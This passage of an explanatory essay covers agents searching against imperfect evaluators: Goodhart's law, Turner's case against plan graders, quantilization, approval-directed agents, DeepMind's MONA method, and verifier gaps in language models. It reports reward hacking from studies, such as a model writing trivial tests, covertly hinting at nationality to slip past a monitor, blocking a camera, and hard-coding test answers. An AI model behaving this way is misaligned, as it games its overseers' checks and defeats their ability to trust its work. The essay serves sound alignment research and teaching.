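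They answer that the agent doesn't have to calculate C. It can pursue U with an anytime algorithm until something interrupts it. An observer may describe the result as a compromise between utility and search cost, but the agent never calculated one. This approach suits a mail sorter that has to act when the next letter arrives, but it doesn't help the house seller, who has to decide when to stop waiting.

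Bounded optimality avoids the regress differently. The machine runs its program without first deciding whether to do so, and V already includes the consequences of the program's computing time. The designer still has to choose the program and could spend forever deciding how, but this choice is made only once, and the agent can then use the program for thousands of decisions.

Economists have a related worry that it is inconsistent to model people as having limited reasoning ability but choosing the best possible way of making decisions. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) followed the regress of deciding how to decide through infinitely many levels and beyond. He showed that it leads to a model of how an agent perceives all its options, including every way of improving its own perceptions. The agent in this model must choose the option it perceives as best, so the assumption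 is consistent. But an agent would still need some other way to know when to stop thinking.

People do stop the regress at some level. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) examines what would make it rational to stop at one level rather than another. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin considers whether the regress is a reason to doubt that optimising is always rational.

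A designer can settle some decisions with a proof. An agent using Russell and Subramanian's doubling schedule never estimates how long it will have or whether such an estimate would be worthwhile. The designer knows in advance that a machine four times as fast will make up for whatever time the schedule wastes. If needing that extra speed is acceptable, the agent has no reason to think about its deadline.

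## Agents that search against an imperfect evaluator

A house seller or a mail sorter scores its options correctly, so it does at least as well with more time to search. But many designers have only a fast evaluator that is sometimes wrong, and an agent that relies on one can end up with a worse plan by searching more thoroughly.

### Why the top-scoring plan is usually overrated

Suppose several plans are all worth 50, and an evaluator gives each one a score of 40 or 60 with equal probability. The scores are right on average. But if an agent picks the higher-scoring of two plans, the chosen plan will have a score of 60 three times out of four, so its average score is 55. With five plans, the average is over 59, although every plan is still worth 50. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

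They also described a correction, which moves each score toward the average. If the plans are worth 50 on average, and error accounts for half the variance in the scores, a plan that scores 90 is probably worth about 70. This works only if the agent knows how large the errors are, and the size of rare errors is hard to know.

Rare errors can do much more damage. Suppose ordinary plans are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the evaluator scores them perfectly. But one plan in 100,000 exploits a fault in the evaluator, so that it scores 1,000 when it is really worth −1,000. The agent draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score:

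| Plans searched | Chance of finding a faulty plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 109 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 186 | −5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 669 | −595 |

Searching 100 plans instead of 10 usually turns up a better ordinary plan. Searching beyond 100 barely improves on that plan, but it keeps raising the chance of finding a faulty one that the evaluator scores highly. Someone who saw only the scores would think the agent was still getting better.

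Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of the law, which tend to appear one after another as the search becomes more powerful. The first comes from ordinary noise. In the last, the adversarial form, something in the search space works against the evaluator, and the paper argues that any large and rich enough space is bound to contain such things. A designer who tests an agent with a weak search may therefore miss them. KataGo also seemed reliable until somebody trained an opponent to look for its blind spots.

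### Turner's case against plan graders

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents in which one part proposes plans solely to get a high grade from another part. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The proposer looks for the plan with the highest estimate. That plan might produce many diamonds, or it might produce something the grader mistakes for diamonds. If the grader is a person, the plan's description might confuse them into writing down an enormous number.

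Turner compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about doing what she would judge to be working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. He starts working less and spending more time near the gym. The first child has no reason to do this, no matter how clever he becomes.

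Turner's argument is about agents whose goal is the grade itself, especially those that search every possible plan. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 plans, and seriously overrating just one could be enough to ruin the result. The argument doesn't apply to everyone who compares plans. A person who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not trying to find whatever would get the highest possible rating for fun. Turner was also not objecting to the use of grades in training.

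Designers could try to make the grader reject suspicious plans, but the proposer would then search for plans that get past the modified grader. Making the grader more intelligent might not be enough either. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that the same would hold for a somewhat smarter grader.

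One reader replied that the argument seemed to prove too much, since a grader could give 1 to a single exact plan for sitting in a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else, and no search could exploit it. Turner agreed, and limited the claim to cases where an agent's search is useful, namely those where the designers want a plan they could not have specified themselves.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted that a wide search would find the grader's errors but doubted that the alternative was any safer. A mother who tries to make her child value hard work might instead produce a child who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Designers might reward an agent for producing pictures that they mistook for real diamonds. The agent could then learn to value the pictures, and would pursue them as effectively as it would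 have pursued diamonds. Shah also thought that an imperfect grader could be good enough if the agent couldn't find the plans that the grader misjudged.

An agent that considers only two or three plans may still be unsafe, according to Shah. Those plans are not random, so something has already selected them from a vast number of possibilities, and it may have selected for the wrong thing.

Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster. An agent that values diamonds will try to avoid plans that only look as if they would produce diamonds, whereas an agent that values high estimates will seek them out. But the agent can avoid only what it recognises as a mistake, and another reader pointed out that what the programmers would regard as exploiting an error might seem to the agent like a clever new idea. Shah imagined a diamond-making agent that discovers a more efficient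 process, but the process adds some impurities, so the agent has to decide whether the results are still diamonds. Turner's distinction explains why the agent would try to answer this correctly by its own standards, but the designers may still have given it the wrong standards.

### Deciding not to search so widely

An agent might also foresee that a wide search would mislead it. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader described an agent whose evaluator is meant to approximate an ideal utility function. Before searching, this agent can evaluate the method "consider a huge number of plans and carry out the one with the highest score". If it knows that its evaluator makes mistakes, it will expect this method to select a plan that the evaluator scores too highly, so it will give the method a low score and not use it.

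In the example with one faulty plan in 100,000, an agent that knew how common and how harmful faulty plans were would stop after searching about 95 plans. Limiting its search this way helps protect it from choosing a faulty plan and sacrifices almost no value, because the best ordinary plan it finds is worth nearly 99 on average.

It is hard for the agent to know when to stop searching. If one plan in 10,000 were faulty, it should stop after about 30. Another reader said that people cannot measure their judgement against their ideal utility function because they do not know what it is. They can still learn something about their own errors by looking for patterns in decisions they regret, watching other people fall for propaganda, and talking to others. An agent could use this to estimate roughly how common ordinary mistakes are, but it would learn much less about a kind of mistake that has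 never happened.

An agent that wants high grades for their own sake has no reason to limit its search as a precaution, because a plan that fools the grader gives the agent what it wants.

### Choosing at random from the best few

Quantilization limits a search without requiring knowledge of which plans are faulty. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

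A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability under γ. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what the trader might do. With q = 1, it imitates the trader, and as q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that the trader might take.

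We can calculate how much harm this could do. Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For actions in the top fraction, P(a) = γ(a)/q, because the probabilities there add up to q and the quantilizer has to scale them up to add to 1. For the others, P(a) is zero. (An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) So P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a would do, and is never negative, then:

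expected harm = ∑ P(a) c(a) ≤ ∑ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × ∑ γ(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted base distribution. A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that amount. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution's expected harm is 0.001, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

Suppose a trader is equally likely to take any of 100,000 actions, 100 of which would cause a crash. The trader then has a 0.1% chance of causing one. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring actions has at most a 10% chance, because in the worst case those 1,000 include all 100 harmful actions. A maximiser always takes the highest-scoring action, so it would be certain to cause a crash if that action were harmful.

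The bound holds regardless of why the harmful actions score well, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the evaluator. Taylor also proved that if designers know only a limit on the base distribution's expected harm, they cannot do better than a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this theorem as the important part of the work. If an agent takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the harm might come from that action, and the bound would fail. *When to use quantilization* adds that if no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability, an agent gets the highest score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

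### Where the bound gives little protection

The designer needs a trusted source to draw actions from. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a language model or an imitator of human behaviour that the designer believes to be safe, then choosing at random from its best suggestions. A simpler method is to draw N suggestions and take the best one. This has a similar guarantee. The chosen action can do no more harm than all N combined, so the expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution. But the imitator might produce harmful actions more often than the people it learned from. An author at the research organisation Forethought has called training a quantilizer an open problem.

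Quantilization is most useful when the trusted source already does well sometimes. Suppose only one in a billion of the actions a person might take would solve some problem. A quantilizer would need a q of about one billionth to have a good chance of solving it. The bound would then allow a billion times the base harm, and few human activities are safe enough for that to be reassuring. A larger q would make the agent safer, but mostly by making it unlikely to succeed.

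The bound can also weaken greatly over a series of decisions. Suppose a trading agent decides once a minute whether to buy or sell a share, and the trusted trader is equally likely to do either. With q = 0.5, the agent is at most twice as likely as the trader to make any one choice, but it could be about a million (2^20) times as likely to make a particular series of 20 choices. In one far-fetched example, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. The agent could produce a dangerous program without making any unusual trade. A designer can avoid this by treating the whole series as one action, but then the agent picks from the best half of all possible series and gains much less.

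The derivation also assumes that the evaluator overlooks only harm. Suppose half of a person's usual actions have hidden benefits of 10 and the other half do hidden harm of 10. These cancel out on average, so the person seems safe to imitate. But if the harmful actions score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only those. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that if neither hidden harm nor hidden benefits are limited, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. If only the harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, never from anything in between.

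Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the score that the agent received differed from what the designer wanted:

| Game | What the designer wanted | What the agent's score measured | What a maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | How far right the car was | Stayed on the hill on the right |
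| Hopper | Stay upright and move forward | How far the robot leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest scores. They did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three games. But they clearly improved on imitating all the recordings only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. A shortage of data may partly explain these results, since there were only 380 recordings of Video Pinball, and the top 1% of these is about four games. In these experiments, limiting the search kept the agents from exploiting the score, but so did imitating all the recordings, which involves no search.

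### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In 2014, Christiano, who described the easy goal inference problem, proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly a person would rate each available option if they considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Hugh only needs to judge each action as it comes up, not distant outcomes or complete plans. If Arthur were playing chess, Hugh would have to rate only the 30 or so legal moves at each turn, not every sequence of moves that might follow. With far fewer options to rate, he is less likely to mistake a bad one for a good one.

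Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail less badly than agents that pursue long-term goals. An agent given the wrong goal for the distant future has a reason to hide the problem from its designers so that they do not correct it. An approval-directed agent will do careless work if its overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, but it will not try to conceal this unless the overseer would approve of concealing it.

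Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, 0.999 to taking a detour and 1 to crossing safely, Arthur takes the detour.

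The main drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the best. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do exactly what Hugh would tell it to. This would still be useful, because Arthur could predict in a moment what Hugh would conclude after several hours. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by improving the agent and the overseer together, with each generation of agents helping people oversee the next. He also suggested building an agent out of many approval-directed parts, so that Hugh could judge each small decision even if the combined result was too subtle for him to follow.

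Turner's criticism applies here too, because Arthur is trying to find the action with the highest rating. Turner thought there was little danger when the agent has only a few possible actions. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, the number of possible actions is vast, and some of them may mislead Hugh. Christiano's answer was that Hugh should also approve the way Arthur thinks. Hugh would not approve of a search for misleading text, so Arthur would not run one. One reader objected that Hugh could also misjudge Arthur's methods. The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the actions. If he is, limiting Arthur to what Hugh understands is a safeguard, but Arthur then contributes little insight that Hugh lacks.

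### MONA, which rewards one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking that the overseer cannot detect. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. It trains the agent to maximise the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, often with a discount for later steps. An agent can therefore learn to do something useless or harmful at one step because it makes a reward easier to get later. MONA trains each action using only the reward for that step, which has two parts:

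reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

In the first test environment, a version of Google's Gemini model received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote a program. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, and the program earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the co-author David Lindner gave the example of a program that should count something in a list. The model might test it only on an empty list, where the answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. MONA used the same rewards but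 did not credit the tests with the reward the program later earned. Its programs earned a lower reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made the teacher English, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities made the model's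 decisions much worse. It did not affect the MONA model's decisions, and that model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The first model may have hidden nationality even without the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still only hinted at it. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

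The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, which earned 1 point and ended the game when the camera detected it. The agent lost 0.01 points for each step. But it could push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, they earn 0.90 and 1.70 points respectively, so an agent that maximises the total will block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns nothing at that step and gets no extra approval, so the agent pushes in one box.

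### How much MONA depends on the overseer

The approval in the grid was calculated from how useful each step was to an agent that already behaved well. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to this approval, the MONA agent was less likely to complete the task. Letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead could make up for this. Even with large errors, some planning distances were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to learn the trick. In this environment, a designer could find a good distance by trying several and watching for the trick, but that would be harder in a task where nobody knew what the trick was.

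Filan asked why MONA did not also lead to trivial tests in the programming task, since these were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner thought the model that rated the tests probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not try rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the rater's scores may be why the agent wrote good ones. Lindner argued that human overseers would also favor thorough tests, because they would find it odd to see the same trivial test every time, even if they could not say what was wrong with it.

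The approval also has to be a prediction. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated the approval by having a fixed copy of the model decide on the rewritten application and checking whether its decision was right. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the fixed copy picked up the hints. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hints, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would approve of the rewritten application without understanding why.

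MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect, so designers should make each step small enough to judge accurately. Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer approves of an action by imagining where it leads, and might imagine it wrongly. For example, an overseer might approve of the first paragraph of a book without realising that the rest would be propaganda for AI. Lindner acknowledged that a superhuman system might make a bad plan look good, but thought that most of the tricks it came across in training would look worse to people than an honest plan.

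### What a limited search gives up

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary ones, almost by definition. Their example is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

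The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so a strange strategy that keeps winning is a good one, and limiting a program in this way would only make it weaker. In the programming and loan tasks, the reward was wrong in some cases, and the agents that searched for more reward did worse at what the designers wanted. When a reward might be wrong, a strange strategy that earns a lot of it could be a discovery like AlphaGo's move or a trick like blocking the camera, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

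In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited damage and designers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They thought MONA might be necessary where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable and designers did not trust their monitors to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because it removes only the failures that the monitor can detect.

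## Language models that generate answers and check them

A language model can write a hundred answers to the same question in a few minutes. If somebody could reliably pick out the right one, even a model that was right once in a hundred attempts would be useful. This works only if checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it, and researchers disagree about how often that is true.

### Is checking easier than finding?

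In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a user can quickly tell whether the site is working. Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

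People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem without solving it, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check a program without reading it. Wei thinks easier checking matters because AI systems learn from large numbers of scored attempts. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He considers a task easy to check if people agree on what a good answer is, can check an answer in seconds and can check many at once. The result should also closely reflect the answer's quality and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

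John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking an answer seems easier than producing one because people draw on problems chosen for being easy to check. Solutions to the problems in the P versus NP question are easy to check by definition. People also prefer to hire others for work they can judge, so their everyday experience is misleading too. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

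One reader replied that someone who asks for a program that stops doesn't need to be able to judge every program. They can reject any program they don't understand and ask for another. They can also ask for evidence. For example, it is easy to choose two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but far harder to recover the primes from the 600-digit product. Someone who wants a product of two primes can require the primes along with it, and then check it quickly.

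If you reject every answer you can't check, you will reject some good ones. A winning chess move may have no short proof, so a player who insisted on a proof would turn down many winning moves. Wentworth raised a different objection, that if whoever writes the answers is looking for one that will fool you, you may accept a bad answer without realising you couldn't check it.

The reader thought that other AI systems could help with this. A security flaw in a long program is hard to find, but much easier to confirm once somebody points it out. The reader had looked at entries in a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. If an explanation isn't convincing, the critic can prove the point by breaking into the system. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that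 are hardest to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Another reader pointed out that fixing every flaw a critic finds doesn't show that none are left.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing "checking is easier than making" with "checking is easy". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth looks around his house at the things he has paid for. He can tell at once that he can sit in his chair. But if his neck gets sore after hours at his desk, he may not notice that the chair and screen are making him hold it at an awkward angle. A reader observed that judging a chair is still easier than building one, but Wentworth can still miss the problem. In the discussion of the piece, he argued that delegating the job of making an AI system safe can be unsafe if our survival depends on even one property that we can't check. Whether we can delegate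 a task therefore depends on how hard it is to check everything that matters about the result, not on whether checking takes less work than doing the task ourselves.

### Two meanings of "generation-verification gap"

Researchers use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for two different things. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use it when a model judges answers more accurately than it produces them. We can call this a judging gap. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use it when a model has produced a correct answer among several, but the verifier (whatever judges whether answers are correct) picks a wrong one. We can call this a selection gap, and they define it as:

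selection gap = Pass@K − success rate

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct. The success rate is the share for which the chosen answer is correct.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, answer each question in several benchmarks 100 times. These are the results of different ways of choosing an answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

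| Way of choosing | Questions answered correctly | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores of ten leading verifiers | 41.3% | 39.7 points |
| Take the first answer | 42.9% | 38.1 points |
| Have the model check its own answers | 43.1% | 37.9 points |
| Take the most common answer | 47.4% | 33.6 points |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of verifiers | 72.1% | 8.9 points |
| Always pick a correct answer if there is one | 81.0% | 0 |

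The model produced at least one correct answer for 81 out of every 100 questions, but its most common answer was correct for only about 47. Choosing the most common answer therefore missed a correct one on about 34 questions. Having the model check its own answers barely helped, so a large gap between these figures doesn't mean that the model can identify which of its answers are right.

The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so the model may have reached some of those correct answers by luck. 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option at least once. On the remaining 19 questions, the model never picked the right option, so it must have strongly favoured the same wrong ones. A better verifier could not have helped with those questions.

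### Sampling until the tests pass

A programmer can have a model keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. But tests rarely cover everything, so a wrong program may pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies how much this limits repeated sampling.

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability p, a correct program always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. The probability that a program is correct, given that it passed, is:

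p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. If 10% of its programs are correct, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, the probability that a passing program is correct is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but don't make that program more likely to be correct. A stronger model that gets 75% of programs right on the first attempt would be more reliable even without tests.

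On two coding benchmarks, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher rates of false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the tests. Real tests therefore do less to help a weak model catch up than a fixed f would suggest.

Further attempts can even make the results worse, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. It has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 problems on any attempt, and can never solve the other 50. As before, 5% of wrong programs pass the tests. The programmer uses the first program that passes, or none if every attempt fails:

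| Maximum attempts per problem | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| 4 | 45 | 12 | 43 |
| 10 | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| 100 | 48 | 52 | 0 |

The model solves most of the problems it can solve in the first few attempts. After that, nearly every program that passes is a wrong answer to a problem it cannot solve. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the programmer should stop after four attempts. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts could be below ten under realistic assumptions about the harm from wrong programs. As with overrated plans, a longer search makes it more likely that the evaluator's mistakes will determine the result.

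### Combining verifiers that make different mistakes

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who cite this work, built Weaver to make better use of imperfect verifiers by combining 33 of them. Some are language models acting as judges, and others are reward models, which are networks that score answers. On some benchmarks, the best verifier's rate of choosing correctly was up to 37.5 percentage points higher than the worst's. A simple average gives good and bad verifiers equal weight, which helps explain why, in the table above, it did worse than taking the first answer.

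Weighting the verifiers properly requires knowing how accurate each one is, which would normally take thousands of questions with known answers. Weaver instead estimates accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and verifiers A, B and C each accept or reject every answer. Suppose also that they make mistakes independently and that each is right more often than wrong. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. A and B, for example, are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of answers and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree on 74%.

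Suppose A accepts an answer that B and C reject. A is right nine times as often as it is wrong, B four times and C one and a half times. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 9 to 6, which is a probability of 60%. A weighted combination would accept the answer, although a majority vote would reject it.

Across four benchmarks, Weaver chose a correct answer for 87.7% of questions, compared with 68.4% when taking the model's first answer and 72.2% when taking its most common one. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Weaver needed to be given the correct answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the model was right overall. Because running all the verifiers took a great deal of computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small network to copy Weaver's judgements, which kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

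The method depends on verifiers making different mistakes. If several of them tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree when they are wrong, and Weaver will overestimate their accuracy. Models from different companies do share mistakes. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether certain false closing prices for the S&P 500 share index were correct. Both models accepted the same false price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

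Weaver also worked less well on very hard math problems, because few of the generated answers were correct. Suppose only one answer in 100 is right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept about five and a half wrong answers for every right one. A verifier that works well when half the answers are correct may be of little use on the problems where people most need help.

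### Learning to check without learning to find

A model might have to learn how to solve a problem before it could judge solutions. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that it doesn't. They studied a kind of verifier that uses a language model's own probabilities. It scores an answer by how much training has changed the probability that the model would write it:

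score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a positive constant. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing each correct answer before training. Training doubles this probability and slightly lowers the probability of every wrong answer. Every correct answer now scores about 0.69 × β, and every wrong one scores just below zero. The scores separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but each correct answer still has only a one-in-500-million chance of appearing. In general, a model can learn to score all correct answers at least δ higher than wrong ones while its probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

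Razin and colleagues then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route only requires making sure that a line joins each point to the next. They trained a small language model on pairs of routes, only one of which was valid. The model picked the valid route in 99.3% of pairs from new networks, but never produced a valid route itself, even for the networks in its training data.

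The experiment shows that a model can learn to check routes without learning to find valid ones, but 99.3% accuracy in checking may not be enough to make up for poor generation. Suppose one random route in a million is valid and a verifier wrongly accepts 0.7% of the others. In a sample of a million routes, the verifier would accept about 7,000 invalid routes, and only about one route would be valid. A short computer program can check these routes perfectly, so nobody needs a language model to do it.

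Verifiers of this kind also depend heavily on an answer's exact wording. Training that raises the score of one answer can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Razin and colleagues think this explains why these verifiers are often less accurate than reward models that compute a separate score.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Wei's sudoku and Razin and colleagues' routes are hard because a solver has to search for the answer. But a model cannot work out a fact it never learned, such as last month's winning lottery numbers. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the gap between generating and checking answers on such facts from the gap on computational problems like sudoku and route-finding. They also describe an aesthetic gap, where someone can recognise great writing but cannot produce it.

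Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari". They trained eight models from four families on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and asked each model to name the cure for the disease or to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. The gap usually closed with further training, though in one of the smaller models it never closed fully. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

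The researchers also replaced some of the facts with new versions. The models learned to give the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one, probably because nothing in their training indicated that the old answer had become wrong. A verifier like this could approve outdated information that it would not write itself.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts when Davidson and colleagues asked them about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If GPT 5.4's judgements of the two scores are independent, it would accept only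 Alice's 0.8 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would accept both or neither.

Here are the averages over all three kinds of fact:

| Model | Gave the correct answer | Accepted correct answers | Rejected false answers | Average accuracy at checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
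| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |

Subtracting the first column from the last makes the judging gap look larger than it is, because a model that guessed at random would score 50% at checking answers and almost nothing at producing them. By this calculation, GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap in the table, at 39 points, but its checking was worse than chance. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing in one of their measures, but not in their comparison of large and small models. Smaller models were worse at both tasks, and most of them accepted more false answers than larger models did.

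Letting the models reason for longer did not help them recall more facts. This makes sense if the facts are missing from their memory, since a longer search would have nothing to find. Longer reasoning did make GPT 5.4 more willing to accept answers, whether correct or false.

The judging gap largely disappears for well-known facts. The models could usually both state and recognise recent S&P 500 prices, which many websites report. This may explain why Yuda Song and colleagues found no gap when they tested a Qwen-2 model on a popular set of factual questions. On other tasks the gap seems to reverse. Peter West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which models can produce impressive work but fail at tasks that test whether they understand it. Because the tasks differed, this result doesn't contradict the one on facts, but nobody has yet fully explained when each kind of gap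 appears.

### Ideas and experiments

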